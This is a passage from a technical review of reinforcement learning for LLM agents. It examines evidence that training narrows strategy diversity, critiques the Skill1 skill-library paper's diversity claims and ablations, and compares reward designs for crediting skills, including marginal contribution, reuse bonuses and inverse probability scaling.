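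The Python counts exaggerate the loss in one respect. A function that tries 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn solves every Level 1 problem, because none of the numbers to be factored exceeds 96. By ModeBench's count, a model that always writes this function uses one strategy out of an average of 229, even though that strategy is a general method. Counting the two members of a factor pair as the same answer removed much of the difference in Python diversity between the training methods.

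### Was the lost variety only error?

Some narrowing is just the agent learning to drop strategies that fail. Suppose an agent takes the countertop route in 40% of its rollouts and the drawer route in 20%, and spends the other 40% on failed attempts at the stove burners. If training removes only the burner attempts, the two routes rise to 67% and 33%. The effective number of behaviours, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, falls from 2.8 to 1.8, but the agent still uses both routes that work.

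Measuring only correct answers avoids this problem. In the example, PCMD is 0.44 both before and after training because each of the two routes keeps the same share of the successes. The falls in ModeBench therefore can't come from the removal of failures alone.

The drops in PCMD could still come from a change in which problems have enough correct answers to count. To check, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers per problem in graph colouring and PantryPlan, and compared only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD in all 30 runs across the three models and both domains.

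Training can also make a model more certain of its mistakes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and found that it became more confident in both its correct and incorrect answers, while the gap in confidence between them shrank. In another run, they adjusted an entropy bonus to keep the model's token entropy near its starting level. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems still rose, and ended higher than without the bonus, so the fall in entropy was not necessary for learning.

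A correctness check doesn't show whether a lost strategy was worth keeping. PantryPlan, for example, accepts any combination of ingredients that meets its limits, including combinations nobody would want to eat.

### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with eight attempts per problem on Levels 1 to 3. On average, the models had between 1.17 and 1.47 effective strategies. The paper contrasts this result, "fewer than 1.5 effective modes", with up to 355 possible solutions, but the two figures describe different problems. The 355 is the average number of valid answers in Level 3 Python, while the averages for the models leave out Python at Levels 2 and 3, where Claude Opus 5 refused nearly every request. Some individual results also exceed 1.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's PCMD of 0.53 on Level 1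 PantryPlan corresponds to 2.1 effective strategies.

On Level 3 graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of attempts at the same problem gave the same colouring. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

More attempts recovered few of the missing strategies. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 512 attempts at each of 32 problems per domain and level:

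| Domain | Known strategies per problem | Found in 512 attempts (Levels 1, 2, 3) | Gain from the last 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | About 6 at Level 1 | 2.53, 2.63, 1.72 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| MathIR | At least 5 | 1.91, 1.00, 0.97 | About 0 at Levels 2 and 3 |
| Python | About 222, 336, 355 | 3.75, 1.44, 1.34 | At most 0.07 at Levels 2 and 3 |
| PantryPlan | 16 to 17 | Between 4.88 and 6.91 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

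If the model had chosen evenly among the 355 valid answers, 512 correct attempts would have produced about 271 different ones. It found one or two because every attempt drew from the same lopsided distribution. A strategy with a 1% chance per attempt has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 512 attempts, but at 0.1% this drops to 40%, and at 0.01% to 5%. Most of the missing strategies must be very rare, so doubling the number of attempts would reveal few of them.

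These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because the researchers had no versions of these models from before that stage. Earlier training or the models' default settings could have had the same effect. The prompt also matters. At Level 2, removing the MathIR prompt's guidance about the order of steps raised the number of strategies in eight correct attempts by about 0.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning off explicit reasoning more than doubled PCMD for xAI's Grok 4.3, from 0.15 to 0.36, but lowered it for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.23 to 0.15.

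Different models often settle on different strategies. In all 21 pairs of models, combining four attempts from each model produced more distinct strategies than eight attempts from a single model, averaged over the two.

### Evidence from pass@k

Pass@k does not measure how successes are divided among strategies, so it detects narrowing only in the extreme case where every working strategy for some problem has become rare, which lowers the score at large k.

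In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. During one training run, success on one attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (success within 256 attempts) fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' lead, because one starting model used valid reasoning in at least one correct answer for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved.

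*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) qualifies this result. Yang retested nine public models to see whether the data supported both a lead for the trained model at small k and a lead for its starting model at large k. Only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had also tested four of the nine. All four visibly fell behind at large k, but three of these crossovers lacked statistical support. The crossovers may still be real, because such tests often miss small losses. For one of the nine pairs, Yang estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

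A tight limit on answer length can also hide a starting model's lead over its trained version, because unfinished answers count as failures. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the results were clearer. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points on one attempt but lost about two points at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Yang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four GRPO settings. All four versions fell behind the starting model at about k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

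The losses came from a small group of problems. Before training, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Of the problems that the starting models could solve, the trained models never solved 2% to 3%, and they nearly always repeated a single wrong answer to them. Collapsing onto an error is different from favouring one correct strategy over another, so pass@k and PCMD can both fall for different reasons.

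*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the starting model must overtake the trained one if training lowers success on the very hardest problems and there are enough problems near that extreme. Otherwise no crossover occurs. This condition could reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with reports that longer training keeps the trained model ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest problems are vulnerable because training has no correct solution to reinforce if no rollout succeeds.

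Results also vary between benchmarks. D'Aliberti and colleagues measured pass@32 on six standard mathematics tests and found that Dr. GRPO lowered it on four and raised it slightly on Minerva and one other. The largest drop was on AMC23, from 87.5% to 76.7%.

### Agents that act over many turns

Researchers have measured strategy diversity much less in tool-using agents than in single-answer tasks. The agent studies covered here measure reasoning text, tool use, success or variety after training. Unlike ModeBench, none of them compares which strategies work on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

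*RAGEN* (2025) reported an early sign of narrowing in a simple game of choosing between uncertain rewards. Agents at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options meant and what rewards they might bring, but later in training their reasoning became repetitive and deterministic. The paper calls this failure an "Echo Trap". Performance in this game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose and then collapsed. In ModeBench, by contrast, variety often fell while accuracy held up or improved.

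Its successor, *RAGEN-2* (2026), describes "template collapse", in which an agent gives nearly identical reasoning for different inputs. The paper measures how much the reasoning varies on the same input separately from how much it depends on the input, much like splitting skill use by task type. Both papers examine the reasoning text, which may not match what the agent does.

Measurements of tool use show different trends. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), the number of different tools an agent used per attempt dropped quickly and stayed low unless training included a reward for diversity. This could mean the agent's strategies narrowed, but an agent that uses one tool per attempt might still choose a different one each time. *DIVE* (2026) found that patterns of tool use became more varied during reinforcement learning on a broad set of synthetic tasks. This fits Jin and colleagues'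 finding that less varied training data usually led to lower entropy. However, an agent whose tool use varies across tasks may still have only one strategy for each task.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after count comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions that needed two linked searches, they counted the different sequences of queries in 64 attempts:

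| Model | Different query sequences per question | Success on one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 | 36.3% | 77% |
| After GRPO | 45.5 | 33.5% | 81% |
| After imitating expert examples | 14.7 | – | 73% |

GRPO did not reduce variety here, but the count includes failed attempts, and a reworded query counts as a new sequence. The agent also became slightly less reliable on these questions, so this is a weak test of whether successful training narrows strategies. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do, because the trained agent solved five questions that the original model never solved and stopped solving only one. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

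The fall after imitation shows that imitation, like reinforcement learning, can narrow a model. It doesn't always do so, because in Yang's experiments a model fine-tuned on examples outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that agents can avoid the pass@k crossover in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. On four interactive benchmarks, including database queries and multi-turn programming, trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents had few turns. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to recovery from mistakes. When they inserted a wrong action into a programming task, the trained agent still succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.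 These results don't rule out a loss of variety, because an agent that always recovers in the same way could produce them.

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, measured variety among successful rollouts in ALFWorld. They described each rollout by the types of action the agent took or the places it visited, and averaged the distances between rollouts. An agent trained with GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps, succeeded 91.6% of the time and had an average distance of 0.086 for places visited. Another agent, trained with an added reward for visiting different places, succeeded 90.5% of the time and had an average distance of 0.132. Training can therefore produce more varied successful rollouts in ALFWorld with only a slightly lower success rate. Without the same measurement for the untrained model,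 it is unclear whether ordinary training removed that variety or never produced it.

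## What the evidence on Skill1 shows

There is fairly good evidence that Skill1 succeeds often. Only one figure supports the claim that its skill library is varied, and that figure can't show which part of the system produced the variety.

### Success rates and ablations

Skill1 succeeded on 97.5% of ALFWorld test tasks, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The strongest competing method, RetroAgent, scored 94.9% when Shi and colleagues ran it themselves. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave p = 0.021. The gap is three or four tasks in a test set of about 140.

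*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, which writes a lesson after each attempt, earns extra reward for partial progress, and retrieves lessons with a UCB bonus. The paper's own three runs averaged 95.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 in the re-run. With the paper's figures, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so Skill1's lead is less certain than the p-value of 0.021 suggests. On WebShop the two methods are practically level, with Skill1 at 82.9% and RetroAgent at 82.3%. RetroAgent's score there matches its published result to the decimal, so Shi and colleagues may have copied it rather than run RetroAgent themselves.

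Shi and colleagues tested which parts of Skill1 matter by removing them one at a time on ALFWorld. Two of those parts are rewards. The distillation reward compares a rollout's outcome with the best utility among the retrieved skills, and the re-ranking reward favours ordering those skills by utility.

| Version | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Full Skill1 | 97.5% |
| No distillation reward | 94.9% |
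| No re-ranking reward | 94.0% |
| Neither reward | 90.2% |
| No skill library | 80.9% |

The library clearly helps. The distillation reward adds 2.6 points, and roughly half of that comes from the Look tasks, where success falls from 98.6% to 85.4% without it. Each ALFWorld test set has at most 18 Look tasks. Removing the reward makes almost no difference on Pick and Pick2. The ablation results don't include standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.6-point gain is due to chance.

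Shi and colleagues also present training curves as evidence that the agent learns to write better skills. One curve tracks how often a new rollout beats the utility of the retrieved skills, and it reaches 0.8 by step 60, as does the success rate. The two measures are nearly the same, because utility is an average of past outcomes, which almost any success exceeds and no failure can. Another curve shows the utility of the top skill rising to 0.91 by step 85. That would also happen if the agent became better at the tasks while the quality of the skill texts stayed the same.

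### The diversity figure

The figure shows t-SNE plots of two skill libraries, one from the full system and one from a version without trained selection and distillation. Each plot highlights the 10% of skills that the agent used most. Shi and colleagues report that the full system uses its skills more evenly and has nearly twice as many "high-frequency skills", which cover a wider region of the plot. In the other version, they write, the most-used skills "huddle together with only limited coverage". They attribute the difference to the distillation reward, which they say pushes the policy towards situations the library doesn't yet cover.

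The Skill1 paper doesn't report entropy, the effective number of skills, or the top skills' share of uses, so it's unclear how much more evenly the skills are used. It also doesn't report whether libraries from other seeds look the same. The wider region in the t-SNE plot is weak evidence by itself, because t-SNE lays out each library separately and distorts areas.

The paper doesn't define "high-frequency skills", which makes the count hard to interpret. The term can't mean the top 10% of a full library, because the reported counts differ. The full system's library reached its limit of 5,000 skills by step 100, and if the other library did too, each would have exactly 500 such skills. If the term means the top 10% of skills the agent used at least once, the full system used nearly twice as many skills, which would be evidence of broader use. If it means skills used more than some fixed number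 of times, a higher count could reflect either broader or narrower use. For example, if 1,000 uses are spread evenly over 100 skills, each skill has ten uses, and none would pass a threshold of 20.

A larger problem is that the two versions differ in more than the distillation reward:

| | With re-ranking reward | Without re-ranking reward |
|---|---|---|
| With distillation reward | 97.5% success, in the figure | 94.0%, not in the figure |
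| Without distillation reward | 94.9%, not in the figure | 90.2%, apparently in the figure |

The re-ranking reward could have produced the spread. The average similarity between tasks and their selected skills rose from 0.51 to 0.60 during training with this reward, and rose more slowly without it. An agent that searches more precisely will tend to retrieve different skills for different tasks, even if it isn't rewarded for writing unusual ones.

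A lower success rate is another possible cause, because only successful rollouts add skills. The version with neither reward solved 74.9% of Look tasks and 79.5% of Cool tasks, compared with 98.6% and 96.1% for the full system, so it would have had fewer chances to store skills for those tasks.

The settings also list a UCB rule for selecting skills during training, which is meant to spread use across skills. Shi and colleagues don't say whether the comparison version kept it. It is also unclear what that version's library contains. The version is labeled "w/o Select. and Distill.", and in the ablations "w/o Distill." means that the agent stores raw records of its attempts instead of written skills. If the label means the same here, the two plots compare different kinds of text.

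Shi and colleagues had already trained a version that lacked only the distillation reward and scored 94.9%. Its usage counts would have been a much better comparison for their claim.

### A skill used 593 times

The paper's case studies include two usage counts, 593 for the microwave skill and 112 for a skill about examining an alarm clock under a desk lamp. A rough calculation suggests both are far above what even use would produce. Each ALFWorld training step has 256 rollouts (16 for each of 16 tasks), and each rollout selects at most one skill. Training took at most about 150 steps, so the agent made no more than about 38,400 selections, or about 7.7 per skill if divided evenly among 5,000 skills. The microwave skill's count is 77 times that average, and the desk-lamp skill's count is about 15 times that average.

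Skills could not have been used perfectly evenly, however, because the library started empty and held 915 skills at step 20 and 3,899 at step 60, so early skills had far more opportunities to be selected than late ones. Once the library was full, the system removed skills with low utility or few uses, and the 38,400 selections include those of the removed skills. The count of 593 may also include test rollouts. Shi and colleagues chose both skills to illustrate successful transfer, so the two skills are not a random sample.

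The number looks less extreme given the mix of tasks. Heating accounts for 13% of ALFWorld's training tasks, which would give about 5,000 heating rollouts if training sampled tasks evenly. The microwave skill would then have guided at most about one in eight of them. The rest may have used skills with different advice, or other copies of "use the microwave". The count therefore shows that the agent didn't use all the skills in the library equally often, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on a handful of them.

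### Re-runs by other researchers

Hou and colleagues also tested Skill1 in their G-Skill experiments, running its released code on two smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Environment | Plain GRPO | Skill1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 76.9% | 82.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | WebShop | 62.8% | 37.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | WebShop | 48.4% | 10.6% |

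The ALFWorld results support the claim that Skill1 improves on plain GRPO, although the gain was uneven. On the 3-billion-parameter model, success on Pick2 rose from 48.3% to 77.5%, but success on Cool fell from 66.4% to 58.4%.

On WebShop, the agent stopped producing rankings and skills that the software could read. The larger model produced no usable rankings in testing, and its library was empty. The smaller one produced a readable ranking only 1.6% to 3.1% of the time and ended with 49 skills. On ALFWorld, every ranking was readable and both libraries were nearly full. A single policy writes the actions, rankings and skills, so training it to shop better may have damaged the format of its other outputs. Hou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

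There are good reasons not to generalise from this failure. Shi and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, which may keep to a format more reliably. They used 16 rollouts per task and allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Hou and colleagues used eight rollouts and a limit of 512 tokens. Skill1's prompt asks the model to analyse its attempt before writing the skill, so a short limit could cut the answer off. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since the same limit caused no trouble on ALFWorld. Hou and colleagues trained each model once per environment and tested that checkpoint five times, so we can't tell from their standard deviations whether another training run would fail in the same way. Hou and colleagues also had an interest in a rival method and less reason to fix problems with Skill1 than with their own system.

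A second set of results suggests that the WebShop failure isn't typical. *UCOB* (2026), which proposes another method for training agents with skills, reports results for Skill1 on three models. Skill1 succeeds on 77.3%, 75.0% and 61.7% of WebShop tasks, and on 92.2%, 90.6% and 65.6% of ALFWorld tasks. These figures differ from the original ones, so they evidently come from separate runs. They too come from a paper that proposes a competing method, which beats Skill1 on both benchmarks with all three models. None of the ALFWorld scores reaches 97.5%, but differences in models and settings could explain this.

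Some later papers list Skill1's results without adding evidence. The table in *Skill-V* (2026) repeats the original 97.5% and 82.9%, and *UniSkill* (2026) takes most of its baseline results from earlier work, including the Skill1 paper.

Success rates from these re-runs don't measure how varied Skill1's skills are, but Hou and colleagues report one relevant count. Their 3-billion-parameter agent's 5,000 ALFWorld skills came from only 525 different task descriptions, nearly ten skills for each. G-Skill's 1,351 whole-task skills came from 663. The count doesn't show whether skills from the same description contain different useful lessons or repeat one lesson in different words. It also doesn't show what the distillation reward contributed, because Hou and colleagues ran only the full system.

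### An experiment that would isolate the reward

Researchers could test the claim about diversity by training three versions of Skill1 that differ only in how they reward a new skill. The first would use the full distillation reward, the second would have no distillation reward, and the third would reward a new skill by the rollout's outcome alone, without comparing that outcome with the utility of the retrieved skills. The third version is needed because training a model to write skills could change the library even if the comparison with existing skills has no effect. All three would keep the re-ranking reward, the UCB rule, the admission rule and the limit of 5,000 skills.

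To compare the versions, researchers could freeze each library and have its agent attempt the same test tasks many times, recording every skill it selects and every rollout in which it selects none. Usage counts from training would be a poorer basis for comparison because they depend on when each skill entered the library. Researchers could then calculate the effective number of skills within each task type, and a Vendi score weighted by use to detect skills that merely reword others. With a fixed rule for labelling strategies, they could also calculate PCMD and see whether varied skills led to varied behaviour. They should compare the versions both at the end of training and at checkpoints with equal success on each task type, because a more successful agent stores skills from more kinds of task.

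Another control would withhold the selected skill in a random half of the rollouts. If the agent's strategies were the same with and without the skill, a varied library would have little effect on what the agent does. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also randomises individual skills, because a skill can get credit for the effects of others retrieved with it. Skill1 could have this problem because it updates the utility of all five retrieved skills after each rollout, although the agent used only one.

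Three seeds per version would probably be too few. With three, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three times the standard deviation between runs. With eight, it has the same chance of detecting a difference half that size. Shi and colleagues report about 30 hours per ALFWorld run on eight GPUs, so 24 runs would occupy one such machine for a month. Publishing the records would let others check the result with less computation. *SkillForge* (2026) already does something similar by releasing library snapshots taken during training and a record of every retired skill, linked by a common identifier.

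If the full reward produced more varied skill use than both alternatives at the same success rate, that would strongly support Shi and colleagues' explanation. If rewarding the outcome alone produced equally varied use, the variety would come from training the model to write skills, not from the comparison with existing ones. If the version with no distillation reward were equally varied, the spread in the original figure would need another explanation, such as the re-ranking reward, the higher success rate or chance.

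## Rewarding a skill for what it adds later

Skill1 compares each rollout's outcome with the records of the skills the agent retrieved, which only approximates what a new skill adds to the library. A more direct method is to run the agent on the same test tasks with and without the skill:

reward for a skill = success rate with the skill in the library − success rate without it

This difference is the skill's marginal contribution. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 household tasks. It has a good microwave skill but no advice on finding a lamp, and it solves only one of the ten tasks that involve examining something under a lamp. It then writes two new skills:

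| New skill | Success without it | Success with it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewording of the microwave skill | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| How to find and use a desk lamp | 80% | 88% | +0.08 |

The lamp skill raises the number of solved lamp tasks from one to nine. The copy gets no reward because the agent could already do what it describes. The rule penalises redundancy without comparing any texts, so it needs no embedding model or similarity threshold.

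GRPO can penalize a skill that earns no reward. If a group contains the lamp skill and three copies of the microwave skill, the lamp skill gets an advantage of +1.73 and each copy gets −0.58. A group of four copies produces no update.

The rule also gives no reward for a second way of heating a plate that succeeds in exactly the same cases as the microwave. A spare strategy has value only on tasks where the usual one fails. An agent trained this way could have a skill for every task type but only one strategy for each.

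A skill's contribution has to be measured against the existing library. D2Skill instead measures against using no skills, and it gives the same credit to all the whole-task skills retrieved for a task. If the original microwave skill raises success from 50% to 80%, a copy retrieved alongside it also gets 30 points of credit. Tu and colleagues therefore need a separate step to remove duplicates.

### SkillMaster's probe tasks

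*SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns a marginal-contribution reward for editing its own library. After each task, the agent reviews what happened and then adds a skill, revises one or leaves the library alone. To test a change, the system picks four related training tasks, called probes, and runs each with the old library and with the changed one. On ALFWorld the probes have the same task type as the task just finished, and on WebShop they have the same product category. Each run gets a score:

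score = 1 + (step limit − steps taken) / step limit if the run succeeds, and 0 if it fails

The reward for the change is then

utility reward = average change in score + 0.3 × (probes that improved − probes that got worse) / 4

The second term favours changes that help on several probes over changes that help a lot on one. During training, a change stays in the library only if its utility reward is above zero.

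In one of the paper's examples, a skill called "Open Then Heat" had the agent put food in the microwave before heating it. But heating worked only while the agent held the food. The agent rewrote the skill as "Heat While Holding Target", and on one probe the heating took two steps instead of eight. With a 50-step limit, that probe's score would rise by 0.12. If the other three scores didn't change, the utility reward would be 0.12/4 + 0.3/4, or 0.105. A rule against similar texts might have rejected this correction, because the two versions describe nearly the same procedure.

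Counting steps works against variety, however. A skill that leads the agent to a slower but equally reliable route gets a negative reward.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned to imitate examples from Claude. Its library started with 58 skills adapted from SkillRL. They calculated advantages separately for actions and library edits so that one kind of reward wouldn't distort the other. The agent succeeded on 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.9% and 72.7% for SkillRL.

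A fairer baseline is an agent with the same imitation training but a fixed library. It scored 92.2% and 75.8%. The review turn alone explains little of the gain, since adding one to plain GRPO without any editing raised success by only 0.8 percentage points. Success fell when Yang and colleagues removed the utility reward or chose the probes at random.

The new skills seem to account for little of the lead. The library grew from 58 skills to 118 during ALFWorld training, but restoring the original library before testing lowered success only from 98.7% to 98.4%. On WebShop, the same change raised success from 82.0% to 84.7%, although the average score fell by 1.9 points. The agent could still edit its library during these tests, so it may have rebuilt some of what it lost. Even so, the new skills together added almost nothing, although each had passed a test of added value. Some may have passed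 by luck, and the policy may have learned to do what other skills describe without needing them.

### SAGE's chains of tasks

SAGE, by Wang and colleagues, credits skills for later use without running separate probes. Each training rollout covers two tasks from the same AppWorld scenario, such as sending a message to two different groups of contacts, and starts with an empty library. The rewards are:

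reward for task 1 = outcome of task 1 + 1 if both tasks succeed and task 2 uses a skill from task 1

reward for task 2 = outcome of task 2 + 1 if task 2 succeeds and uses a skill from task 1

The bonus on task 1 gives the agent a reason to write code that will be useful later, even if that code doesn't help with the current task.

Wang and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude. Each reinforcement learning step then used two tasks from each of 24 scenarios, with eight rollouts per task. The SAGE agent completed more whole scenarios than the GRPO agent, solved 72.0% of individual tasks against 69.2%, and produced 59% fewer tokens. The token savings seem to come mostly from the imitation stage, because a GRPO agent that started from the same imitation-trained model produced even fewer tokens.

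| Version | Individual tasks | Scenarios with all three tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| Reward for task outcomes only | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| Bonus whenever both tasks succeed, with or without reuse | 67.9% | 56.6% |
| Chains of three tasks | 70.6% | 54.8% |
| Full SAGE, tested without skills | 71.4% | 54.8% |

The last row gives the marginal contribution of the whole library at test time. Having skills barely changed the number of tasks solved, but it raised the share of fully solved scenarios by 5.9 points, or about three of the 56 in the test set, so the remaining failures must have fallen in fewer scenarios. One would expect this if the agent applied the same method to all three tasks in a scenario, so that they tended to succeed or fail together.

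### Why reuse can increase concentration

SAGE's bonus depends on whether the agent used a skill and succeeded, not on whether it would have failed otherwise. In the paper's examples, the agent often writes a function for logging in to an app and calls it again in the next task. Suppose it has this function and another for splitting a bill, and attempts 100 later tasks:

| Skill | Tasks that use it | Successes with it | Successes on the same tasks without it | Reuse bonuses | Successes added |
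|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 90 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Splitting a bill | 10 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The login skill earns nine times as many bonuses, although the agent could have logged in without it. A policy trained on these bonuses learns to write and call skills that apply to almost every task, so those skills get used even more. SAGE's bonus is also the same size whether the second task uses one skill or five, so a single login function is enough to earn it.

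SAGE also limits this tendency by prompting for multi-step functions that don't resemble existing ones. It starts each chain with an empty library, so no skill can build up a long record in training. The reuse bonus led to larger libraries and more skills in use than the two alternative rewards did, which is some evidence against narrowing. The success rate on tasks that used skills stayed about the same.

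Neither paper measures how diverse the agent's skill use was. Wang and colleagues count the skills the agent used but don't measure how its uses were spread among them. Yang and colleagues report the size of the library and how often the agent edited it.

High reuse can also be a good sign. *ContinualSkillBench* attributes GPT-5.3-Codex's frequent reuse to general procedures built from several tasks, but only a comparison with runs without the skill would rule out habit.

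Such comparisons show that retrieved skills can add little. In *SkillCenter*, skills found by keyword search never did better than irrelevant skills of the same length. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that could find only general-purpose skills. Compared with having no skills, Claude scored 3.0 percentage points higher, while the Kimi and Qwen models scored slightly lower. Claude used skills in only 16% of its attempts, so this is weak evidence about general skills that an agent uses constantly.

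### Noise and the cost of reducing it

A marginal contribution is the difference between two uncertain success rates, and four probes give only a rough estimate. For the two skills in the first example, the chance that more probes succeed with the new skill than without it is:

| New skill | Four random tasks | Four tasks of the skill's own type |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 42% | Over 99% |
| Copy of the microwave skill | 26% | 27% |

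(This assumes independent runs and equal difficulty within each group of tasks, with a success rate of about 88% on everything except lamp tasks.) Related probes make a large gain easy to see because they don't dilute it with tasks the skill can't affect, but they do little to reveal that a skill is a copy.

SkillMaster's formula also counts steps, so exact ties are rarer, and a skill with no effect has close to an even chance of a positive reward. Copies still receive zero reward on average, so training on the reward doesn't encourage the agent to write them, but the admission rule keeps those that get a positive reward by chance. The review prompt's instruction not to restate existing skills may keep out more copies than the reward does.

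More runs would help, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 88% on random tasks requires about 330 runs with each library. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of skills twice by comparing success with each skill to success with none. The two estimates had opposite signs 23% of the time with one run per condition, and still 16% of the time with eight. Testing four candidate skills with eight runs each, plus eight without a skill, takes 40 extra runs per task.

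SkillMaster needs eight extra rollouts per edit, yet its training time rose by only 32%. The agent proposed edits after about 19% of tasks early in training and 2% by the end, so most tasks needed no extra rollouts.

*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed new version of the library without extra rollouts by splitting each GRPO group between the old version and the new one. The version that succeeds more often gradually gets more of the rollouts, and the system chooses between them every five training steps. A 4-billion-parameter agent reached 89.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 62.7% when the system accepted every new version untested. Because a new version can contain several edits, a duplicate skill can still be accepted along with a useful one. The test also doesn't train the model that writes the skills.

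Zhong and colleagues reuse old test runs instead of doing new ones. Their method favours a skill if reading it makes the model's past successes more likely and its past failures less likely. This saves compute but could discourage new strategies. If every earlier attempt succeeded by going to the countertop, a skill that recommends going to the drawers would probably make those attempts less likely and get a negative score.

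### Which tests, and which skill came first

Probes of one task type can't reveal harm to other types. A new lamp skill might improve lamp tasks but displace better advice when the agent has to find a plate. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Song and Wei that started with small sets of skills, each of which had raised success by at least four percentage points. When they expanded the library to 202 skills, success fell by 21 points. Measuring each skill's contribution separately would not have predicted this.

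A skill's contribution also changes as the policy learns. Zhong and colleagues found that skills helped on average on tasks that, without them, the agent solved in fewer than half of its attempts, and hurt on tasks it solved in most attempts. A skill that was worth rewarding when it entered the library can therefore become useless later.

Credit also depends on the order in which skills arrive. If the agent writes the lamp skill twice, the first copy gets 0.08 and the second gets 0. Once both are in the library, removing either one changes nothing, so a pruning rule that tests skills one at a time would score both as worthless. If it then deleted both, success would fall by eight points. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) likewise reports that removing either of two redundant instructions within a skill barely affected the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

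The paper's remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an item's contribution over every possible order of arrival. Each lamp skill would get 0.04. These values are a better basis for pruning, but using them as a training reward would reward the agent for writing the second copy. Order-dependent credit avoids this only if the system tests skills one after another. If eight rollouts on the same task all propose the lamp skill, all eight can receive the full 0.08 when the system compares each proposal with the same old library.

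## Giving rarer successes more credit

If a second strategy works in exactly the same cases as the first, it adds no successes, so a reward for added success gives an agent no reason to keep it. Other methods keep the same test of success but change how training divides credit among the rollouts that pass it.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues blame collapse on the way an outcome's current probability multiplies its own update. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides that probability out again. In IPS-GRPO, the version for GRPO, each rollout's reward becomes

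scaled reward = reward / max(share of the group with the same outcome, *ε*)

The floor *ε* limits how much a very rare outcome can earn. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Take a group of eight rollouts in which five succeed with strategy A, one succeeds with strategy B and two fail. If *ε* is too small to matter, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Plain GRPO | Scaled reward | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
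| Each success with A | +0.58 | 1 / (5/8) = 1.6 | −0.17 |
| The success with B | +0.58 | 1 / (1/8) = 8 | +2.54 |
| Each failure | −1.73 | 0 | −0.85 |

A's five scaled rewards add up to 8, the same as B's single reward. However, A's successes now score below the group's average of 2, so training makes A less likely even though it is correct. In general, if a group contains *m* successful strategies, a strategy loses probability when it accounts for more than 1/*m* of all the rollouts, including failures. This cannot happen when only one strategy succeeds.

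The signal against failure also gets weaker, and the checker's mistakes do more harm. If B were a wrong answer that the checker had accepted, IPS-GRPO would reinforce it more than four times as strongly as plain GRPO would.

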